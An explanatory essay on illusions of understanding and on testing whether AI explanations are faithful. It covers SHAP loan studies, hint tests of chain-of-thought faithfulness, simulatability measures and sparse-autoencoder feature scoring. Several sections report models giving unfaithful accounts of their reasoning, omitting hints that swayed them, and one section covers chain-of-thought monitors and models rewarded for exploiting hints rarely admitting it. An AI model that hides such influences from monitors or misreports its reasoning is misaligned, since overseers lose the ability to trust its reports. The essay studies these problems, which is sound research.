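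The psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that the first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation, based on two of the original studies, that puts the drop at 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average later rating would be lower than about 69% of the first ones. Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015) quotes Rozenblit and Keil as saying that the drop shrank but did not disappear when they warned people that a test was coming.

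Rozenblit and Keil also tested whether people's ratings of their own knowledge fell as much for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films, as they should if people were just overconfident in general. According to *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), ratings did not fall for procedures and fell much less for facts and plots.

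*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four reasons why mechanisms might be different. People overestimate how much they will remember of something they have seen. They also mistake being able to name the main parts for knowing how the parts work together. Most people have little practice explaining complicated things, and it is hard to tell when an explanation is finished. Someone who has named the capital of France knows the answer is complete, but an account of how a toilet flushes could always include more detail.

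### Which question are people answering?

Part of the illusion may come from ambiguous wording. "How well do you understand a zipper?" could refer to how to use one or how its teeth lock together. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 students either the original instructions or new ones that told them to rate their knowledge of the physical and mechanical workings. The new instructions reduced the illusion by 0.60 standard deviations. The illusion disappeared for a manual air pump and shrank for a zipper. The original procedure had therefore exaggerated how much the students overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms.

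Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also expected people to know more than they managed to write down. They asked some students to compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, hoping this would bring out the causal relations between the parts. The students' explanations were still shallow, and their illusion of explanatory depth increased.

In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Only the pictures differed between the two groups. Half the students saw the whole device, such as a closed stapler, and the others saw it taken apart or opened up. On average, students rated their understanding 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the ones with visible parts. A photograph of an engine contains more information about how a car works than a photograph of a closed bonnet,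 but the students who saw the engine felt that they understood less. In a second experiment without pictures, true-or-false questions about mechanisms also led to lower ratings than questions about functions.

The same ambiguity affects explanations of AI. A loan officer who says they understand the bank's model may mean that they know what the scores are for, or that they know how the model would score an applicant with a different income. Researchers cannot tell which of these the officer means if the only question in their survey is "Do you understand the system?"

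### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

The usual account of the illusion is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of a zipper by trying to explain how it works. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by having people explain one thing and then rate their understanding of six things again. The first two experiments used devices such as zippers, helicopters and quartz watches. The third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining something.

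| Average rating, before → after | The thing they explained | The five other things | Control group, all six things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | no control group |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People lost confidence about things they had not tried to explain. In the third experiment, those who explained a speedometer or snow rated their understanding of that topic slightly higher afterwards, while their ratings for everything else fell. Finding particular gaps therefore cannot fully explain the loss of confidence. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain one thing may make people feel ignorant in general, and so less sure of other topics. They also consider whether the illusion is just general overconfidence, which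 would be hard to reconcile with the results for procedures and facts.

In the second experiment, the control group's ratings fell by 0.19, about half as much as after an explanation, even though copying a description of a bedroom cannot reveal anything about zippers. Some of the drop in studies without a control group may therefore come from answering the same question twice.

### What makes a shallow explanation feel deep?

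People in these experiments judged their own knowledge, but readers of an explanation also have to judge what someone else has written, and irrelevant detail can mislead them. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of 18 psychological phenomena, each with a good or a bad explanation. The bad ones mostly restated the phenomenon. Some versions of each explanation also included an irrelevant remark about the brain.

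One item from this line of research concerns the attentional blink, in which people who see two pictures of houses in quick succession miss the second. A good explanation is that they were still processing the first house and had too little attention left for the second. A bad one is that they missed the second house because it came later in the sequence. The added remark is that frontal lobe areas, which earlier research had linked to attention, were involved. This remark gives no further reason for the blink in either explanation.

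The 81 participants without training in neuroscience could tell the good explanations from the bad ones, but irrelevant remarks about neuroscience made the bad ones much more satisfying to them. On a scale from −3 to +3, the remarks raised the average rating of the bad explanations from below zero to slightly above it. The remarks also swayed 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. They did not sway the 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when the remarks were added.

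Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, tested whether irrelevant information makes an explanation more appealing only when it is about the brain. They wrote explanations for phenomena from several sciences and added irrelevant information from the next more fundamental science, such as chemistry for a biological explanation. People preferred these versions even when the added information was not about the brain, which suggests that they are attracted to explanations that mention smaller parts and more basic processes in general.

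Several teams have replicated the original neuroscience result, but the size of the effect is less certain. The Field Guide, a collection of research summaries on psychological safety, describes a 2024 replication in *Royal Society Open Science* that did not fully reproduce the finding. It treats this as a correction to the size of the effect in one population, not a refutation.

This preference is a poor guide to depth. Weslake's gas example showed that a description of every molecule can be a worse explanation than the gas law, and in these experiments the lower-level information added nothing to the explanation. Explanations of neural networks often mention smaller parts of this kind, such as units, layers and activations. CLIP's units for written words had explanatory value because researchers could use them to predict the effect of other paper labels. The statement "A unit in a late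 layer was active" would sound similar, but researchers couldn't use it to predict anything.

Other irrelevant material also makes people feel they understand more. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people rated their understanding of neuroscience findings higher when they saw images of brain activation than when they saw the same information in a bar graph. In another experiment, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". People also feel they understand a phenomenon better when they hear that scientists understand it.

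### Predicting a loan model

Chromik and colleagues studied the illusion of explanatory depth with a real AI model and tested what participants had learned. Participants acted as private lenders on a website where people ask for loans. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (100 in this case), predicted each applicant's risk of missing a payment from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents.

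The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. It starts from the average risk in the data, here 32%, and gives each fact a contribution φ in percentage points, so that

predicted risk = 32% + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇.

The method calculates a fact's contribution by adding it to different combinations of the other facts and taking a weighted average of how much the prediction changes. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 points. Participants saw 16 applicants in a spreadsheet, with red cells for facts that raised the risk and blue cells for facts that lowered it. They could also load other applicants, or make one up and see its prediction.

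Each contribution is correct for that applicant but may not hold for the next one. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk only for people who are both self-employed and living in the countryside. SHAP would give 5 points to each fact when comparing such a person with someone who is neither. A reader might conclude that self-employment adds 5 points, but the model adds nothing for a self-employed person in a city. In the earlier loan example, the spreadsheet gives many separate cases, and the reader has to guess the rule.

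A moderator supervised 40 participants by video call, and 107 crowd workers, all with university degrees, did the study alone. Most people in both groups reported little practical knowledge of AI. The crowd workers first looked at predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaves, predicted its output in eight cases, and saw how many they had got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

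| Average felt understanding after … | 40 supervised participants | 107 crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | stage not included | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' average rating of their own understanding from 4.33 to 4.75. By the end, 72% of them rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, as did 63% of the supervised group. The crowd workers' final average was also lower than their average before they had seen any explanation.

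Measured understanding was low throughout. Six of the eight questions asked which of five bands the predicted risk would fall into, and two asked people to pick the applicant with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Someone guessing at random would get about

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9

right. The supervised participants averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. This is better than chance, but it means that people who had rated their understanding above the middle of the scale were wrong about roughly two cases in three. Their errors were not wild. On average, the supervised participants were about one band away from the correct answer, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

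Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how some of the errors arose. All six noticed that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how strongly. They remembered striking cases as rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked another fact that had also mattered, such as gender. Some assumed that the effect of having more dependents must always go in one direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

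The study cannot show how much, if anything, the explanations taught people, because everyone who took the prediction test had already seen them. It also had no group that only rated itself repeatedly, which Meyers and colleagues later showed to be a problem. Repetition probably explains little of the drop in the crowd workers' ratings, however, because their average hardly moved over three ratings and then fell by a whole point when they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to images or text, or to professionals who assess loans, such as risk managers.

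### Hidden defects and technical experts

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations generally raised people's ratings of an AI system's competence, whether or not it had performed well. The study used systems that answer questions about pictures. An explanation should be most useful when a system has a defect that its users need to find, so the researchers created one by giving the system some pictures in greyscale, which left it without access to colours. Participants saw its answers with or without explanations and judged what it could do. The researchers had expected the explanations to make the limitation easier to notice.

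This is a more serious failure than the one in the loan study, where people overestimated their understanding but had learned at least a little. Here, the explanations made a faulty system look better. Someone deciding whether to rely on it would have learned more from a few test questions about colours.

Technical training only partly protects people from misjudging explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used common interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. Chromik and colleagues cite the study because even these professionals took the charts at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

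The experts in the neuroscience experiments did much better. They had to judge whether a remark from their own field supported an argument, which is close to what they do at work. Knowing how to build an AI model may not give someone the same practice in spotting a bad explanation of it. Specialist knowledge can also make people overconfident. Gaviria and Corredor describe research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their degree subject, but not everyday topics.

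### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of any length, so length and fluency are weak evidence that an explanation is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the explanations that models write by default. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

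The researchers then reworded the explanations to express more or less doubt, in line with the model's internal confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The second result is more important because general warnings can make people less confident about every answer, right or wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on behaviour. In an experiment with 308 participants, people relied more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when the model explained them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. If a model learned to write more consistent explanations without giving more accurate answers, readers would therefore lose the useful clue that contradictions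 provide.

In both experiments, the explanations gave reasons for an answer about the world, which a reader could in principle look up. An explanation of why the model gave that answer is harder to check, because the reader cannot look up the model's computation. The results suggest that length and fluency would make these explanations seem more plausible too, but neither experiment measured how well people judge whether such an explanation is faithful to that computation.

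*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may also count what they can get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge, and may take a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source. In experiments that Zemla and Corral cite, people rated their understanding higher when they had access to the internet, which supports the first claim for the internet.

### What makes people better judges?

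Having to explain something usually makes people less sure of themselves, but only if they put in some effort. In the loan study, 48% of the supervised participants lowered their ratings after writing an account of the model, which took them almost 11 minutes. The crowd workers spent under 7 minutes on it, and only 25% lowered their ratings. Making predictions had little effect on its own, and the supervised group became slightly more confident. The crowd workers' ratings dropped sharply when they saw which of their predictions were wrong.

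People can become less confident in their understanding without judging it more accurately. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, explaining how a zipper works lowered people's ratings of their understanding of helicopters and snow, which some of them may have understood well. The researchers did not test this knowledge, so some of the new ratings could have been less accurate than the old ones. They also did not measure how long the effect lasts, but suspect that it is short-lived. Feedback on predictions is more informative because it depends on what the person knows. In the loan study, the size of the final drop in ratings varied with the number of correct predictions, although the crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even when they got five out of eight right.

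Even when people become less sure that they understand something, they may not change their opinions or behaviour. An influential 2013 study reported that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. In three later replications, people again felt that they understood the policies less, but their positions did not become more moderate. Similarly, a manager who admits to not understanding an AI model may keep relying on it.

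Researchers can test their own understanding in the same way. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, which means recording predictions and planned analyses before seeing the data, and formal models, which turn a vague idea into definite equations. Someone who believes that a classifier recognises tench by the fingers holding the fish could write down how far the score should fall without the hand, then crop the hand out of the photograph. If the score barely changes, the researcher can't easily reinterpret the written prediction to fit. Researchers can also test the explanation itself by measuring how well people who have read it predict the model's outputs.

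Another approach is to grade explanations by the kind of information they contain. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine-Generated Explanations*, propose an Explanation Scorecard with seven levels, based on how much an explanation helps someone make sense of a system. Low levels cover clues such as highlighted features and examples of the system's successes. Middle levels cover how the system works and reaches its decisions, and the highest levels cover its failures and the reasons for them. They applied the scale to recent research and found that many systems still offered only low-level explanations.

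In the tench example, a heatmap would be near the bottom of the scale. An explanation that traces the route through "hands holding fish" would score higher, and one that explains why the classifier mislabels other fish that people hold up would be near the top. A developer who has only produced heatmaps can use the scale to see what kinds of information are missing. Because the scale doesn't depend on readers' satisfaction, making an explanation longer or adding a remark about layers should not raise its score by itself.

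But the levels describe what an explanation is about, not whether it is true, so a false account of why a classifier fails would belong on the same level as a true one. Explanations can also rank differently on this scale than they would by depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense. The bank's full loan rule lets a reader answer every what-if question about income and debt, while "the model sometimes fails for people with unusual incomes, because it saw few of them in training" concerns failures and their causes but lets a reader predict hardly any decisions. A high score also does not show that a particular reader has understood the explanation. Checking that still requires a test such as the eight loan predictions.

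## How is a true explanation told from one that only sounds right?

Language models now write many of the explanations of language models. A person can ask a model why it gave an answer, read the chain of thought it wrote before answering, or have a second model describe what one of the first model's features responds to. These explanations all read smoothly whether or not they are true. In one simple case, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could compare a model's account of itself with the computation behind its answer.

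### How a model adds 36 and 59

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced the features between the question and the answer and found two computations running in parallel, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

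Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. The reply was therefore a good description of how people add.

The researchers' own account is incomplete because their method captures only a fraction of the computation, but they tested parts of it by intervening in the model. When the model had to complete a year in another text, they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8.

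Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classify this example as "lossy, not false", meaning that the explanation leaves something out. That seems too generous, since the reply also includes a step that the researchers did not find. And the model wrote the reply after the answer, so the reply can't have helped to produce that answer.

### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

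Anyone who rated the reply about carrying the 1 would probably have given it full marks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such ratings measure plausibility and should play no part in judging faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model's computation, so they cannot tell whether the explanation matches it. They can only compare it with how they would have reached the answer themselves. Comparing it with a reference explanation written by an expert has the same problem, because that also reflects how a person would reason.

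Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs in a text when its output is correct, and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlighted words had affected the system's output.

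They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Researchers have since developed several tests that measure faithfulness as a number, and none of them depends on whether readers like the explanation.

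### Planting a hint

Researchers usually do not know what caused a model's answer, but they can add a known cause to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong option.

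In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. Its main result, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint, for instance, attributed that option to a Stanford professor. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from another option to the hinted one, which happened in 10,276 cases. Only in those cases did Young check the reasoning for the hint, so

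faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. As a second measure, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and sent the cases without a match to a panel of three models. Young also ran a separate keyword search on the final answer, the part users normally read.

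| Model | Acknowledged in reasoning, Claude as judge | Acknowledged in reasoning, keywords then panel | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

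The rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Qwen3.5-27B discloses almost all the influences by one measure, but leaves out nearly a third by the other. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then appears to ignore the professor's opinion. Across all models, the two measures gave rates of 97.3% and 53.9% for the professor hint.

DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also almost twice the earlier 39%. Young thinks this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know which hints and judge were used.

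Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. Claude judged that they acknowledged a hint from an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Model size made little difference.

Young interprets the low rates for final answers as suppression of something the models had recognised. The cause may be more ordinary, since models keep their final answers short and usually argue for an option without saying how they reached it. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer misses the same information.

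### What a mention leaves out

A model can pass the hint test without explaining how the hint affected its answer. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, and suggested that the answer was 4. Tracing the model's features showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer, arriving at an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 times 5 is 4.

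Suppose the model's reasoning had begun, "You suggest 4, so let me check that." It would have counted as faithful under the hint test. But a reader would have mistaken the steps that followed, which the model had picked to reach 4, for an independent check. The reader also couldn't tell from that sentence whether the model would have followed a different suggestion, or the same one on a problem it could solve. The test requires only a one-step explanation, that the model gave its answer because of the hint.

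The test also detects only omissions. If the reasoning mentions the hint and adds three other reasons that had no effect, it still passes.

On the other hand, some explanations that fail the test may be better than they look. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models: at least 80% of the chains of thought left out the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had contributed to the answers without mentioning the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning. For example, a hint towards option C might lead a model to write mostly about evidence for C,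 which would then make C more likely.

This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer and isn't just added afterwards. But the reasoning doesn't explain why the model wrote about C, because it still leaves out the professor who prompted the model to do so.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one out of k would mention the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, the figure for one model, gemma-3-4b-it, was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model had been leaving the hint out for brevity. But the measure rises quickly with k. If a model mentioned the hint in only one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

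1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%,

and a user normally sees one attempt. Their comparison between hints is more informative. When they hid the answer in the question's metadata or marked it with black squares, extra samples made little difference, which suggests that those omissions were not a matter of brevity.

The hint test is also becoming less useful, because it only works on models whose answers change in response to hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

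### Predicting the model's other answers

Another kind of test measures whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions, rather than whether the explanation gives the real cause of the original answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The researchers then ask the model about penguins and check whether the reader was right. People may make the predictions, but their opinion of the explanation doesn't count, because the researchers score each prediction against the model's actual answer.

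Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten altered questions for each explanation, and discarded those for which the explanation implied no answer. They then calculated

precision = correct predictions ÷ altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer,

and measured generality as 1 minus the average similarity between those questions. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly", since it covers a more varied set of questions. Together the two measures come close to depth.

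In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is sensible and its facts are correct. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered "no", although the same explanation would suggest "yes".

Such failures were common. On a set of yes-or-no questions, people who read GPT-4's explanations predicted its other answers correctly 81% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written beforehand to be clearly more informative. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, they forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen, and the share of correct predictions fell from 83% to 38%.

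They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so careless rating cannot account for the result. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's argument: training a model to write explanations people approve of might not make the explanations more informative.

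Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that readers can often guess a model's next answer without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the same readers predict twice, with and without the explanation, and calculate

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation reduces their errors by 30% (0.09 ÷ 0.30).

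Mayne and colleagues took their questions from real tables of data, such as records of patients with suspected heart disease. Each altered question described a case that differed in at most two facts, such as age and cholesterol. Five language models read the explanations. The explanations came from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains between 11% and 37%. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

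Some explanations instead led all five readers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the large commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men again, which no reader could have predicted from the principle.

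Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can explain its own answers better than other models can. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better, but not by much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Most of the benefit apparently comes from reasons that any capable model could have supplied.

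In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained pairs of models on identical data about one model in the pair, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. The two experiments differ too much to contradict each other directly, since only Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to make predictions. Neither suggests that a model has much special insight into itself.

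Karvonen and colleagues also moved the test from tables to real users' prompts. They looked for odd behaviour in the model's responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function call in a program, randomNum(10, 2), as returning values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

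They used thousands of such experiments to evaluate three tools that turn a model's activations into words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the text alone or with descriptions from one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions nearly always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions presented them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Like a heatmap, a list of everything active in the model does not by itself explain the behaviour.

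An explanation can score well on a prediction test even if it describes the wrong computation. Someone who wrongly believes that the model adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 will predict that it answers 75 for 48 + 27, and will be right as long as the model adds correctly. Only unusual cases would expose the error, such as sums that the model gets wrong in a way that carrying would not produce, or interventions inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation.

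The result also depends on which altered questions the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the reader has to guess what weight the model would give for the bill, and a wrong guess would not show that the explanation was wrong.

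### Scoring the description of a feature

Researchers also explain a model's parts in words, such as "this feature responds to parts of the body". Many of these features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A model can have between 100,000 and 10 million of these features, far too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another test them.

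*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a common procedure. The researchers run the model on 50,000 fragments of text and record how active the feature is on each word or piece of a word, on a scale from 0 to 10. They show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the highest activations and ask when the feature becomes active. GPT-3.5 then receives only the description, together with five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones, and predicts the activation on every word. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the actual ones a,

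score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

Suppose a feature responds only to the word "hand", but its description is "parts of the body". The feature's actual activations on the words "hand", "knee", "the" and "near" are 8, 0, 0 and 0. A reader of the description predicts 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.58. If the text contains "table" instead of "knee", the reader predicts 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the same description scores 1. The test can reveal that a description is too broad only if the sample includes a word that the description wrongly covers, and five fragments chosen for high activation may not include one.

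A simpler version asks only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. For M passages, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

which is the share of passages for which the prediction ŷ matches the actual result y. This is easier to compute, but it no longer matters whether the reader knew which word activated the feature.

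*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes tests that can reveal when a description is too broad. A model writes new text from the description, and researchers check whether the feature responds. If a feature that doesn't respond to knees or elbows were described as "parts of the body", the model would soon write about them and the feature would stay inactive.

Other problems are harder to fix. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one description can fit many features. If forty features all respond to parts of the body, that description may be correct for each, but it doesn't tell a researcher which one to ablate. The paper also cites a finding that features from a network with random weights score about as well as those from a trained one. A random network still reacts differently to different words, so a description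 of its reactions can be accurate even though it has learned nothing. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline.

Even a fair score of 1 would show only that the description correctly states what activates the feature. An explanation also needs to cover what the feature does to the output, and finding that out requires ablation or patching, as in tests of proposed circuits.

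### Is partly faithful reasoning good enough for a monitor?

In response to the failures of chains of thought, many researchers argue that an overseer does not need a complete explanation. A monitor (a person or another model) reads the reasoning to catch specific kinds of bad behaviour, and one revealing sentence may be enough. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the reasoning, which differs from whether the reasoning reflects everything that shaped the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended the value of imperfect reasoning in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites.

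Some of the hint experiments support this. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved cheating, through a stolen answer key or knowledge of how the grader worked. These are the hints a monitor would most want to find. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Such reasoning would be a poor explanation of the model's answers in general, but a monitor looking for harmful influences could use it.

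Other results are less reassuring. Young reports that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Mayne and colleagues caution that their positive results come from settings where models had no clear reason to misreport, and leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide something. The way a model is trained clearly matters, but *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured faithfulness and monitorability separately and found that training for more economical reasoning can leave both intact.

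More faithful reasoning does not guarantee better monitoring either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail because the task is too hard for it. In its security experiment, a jury of language models fell short even though it could see the reference answer. The paper recommends reporting results for a specific monitor and kind of failure, compared with a baseline, because a domain expert or a monitor with software tools might succeed where the jury did not.

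Barez and colleagues also recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for monitoring, but they object to researchers relying on them for more than that. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and in 21.7% of them the method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

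## How do researchers test whether a proposed mechanism is complete?

A proposed circuit is meant to fully explain at least one behaviour of a network by identifying the parts that produce it and how they are connected. The explanation is complete to the extent that it includes everything that matters for the behaviour. Researchers test it by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. Even if it does, the removed parts may have performed some of the same functions as the circuit, in which case the explanation will give wrong predictions once somebody changes the network. Researchers have several ways of measuring completeness, but an incomplete explanation can score well on each of them.

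### How GPT-2 picks the right name

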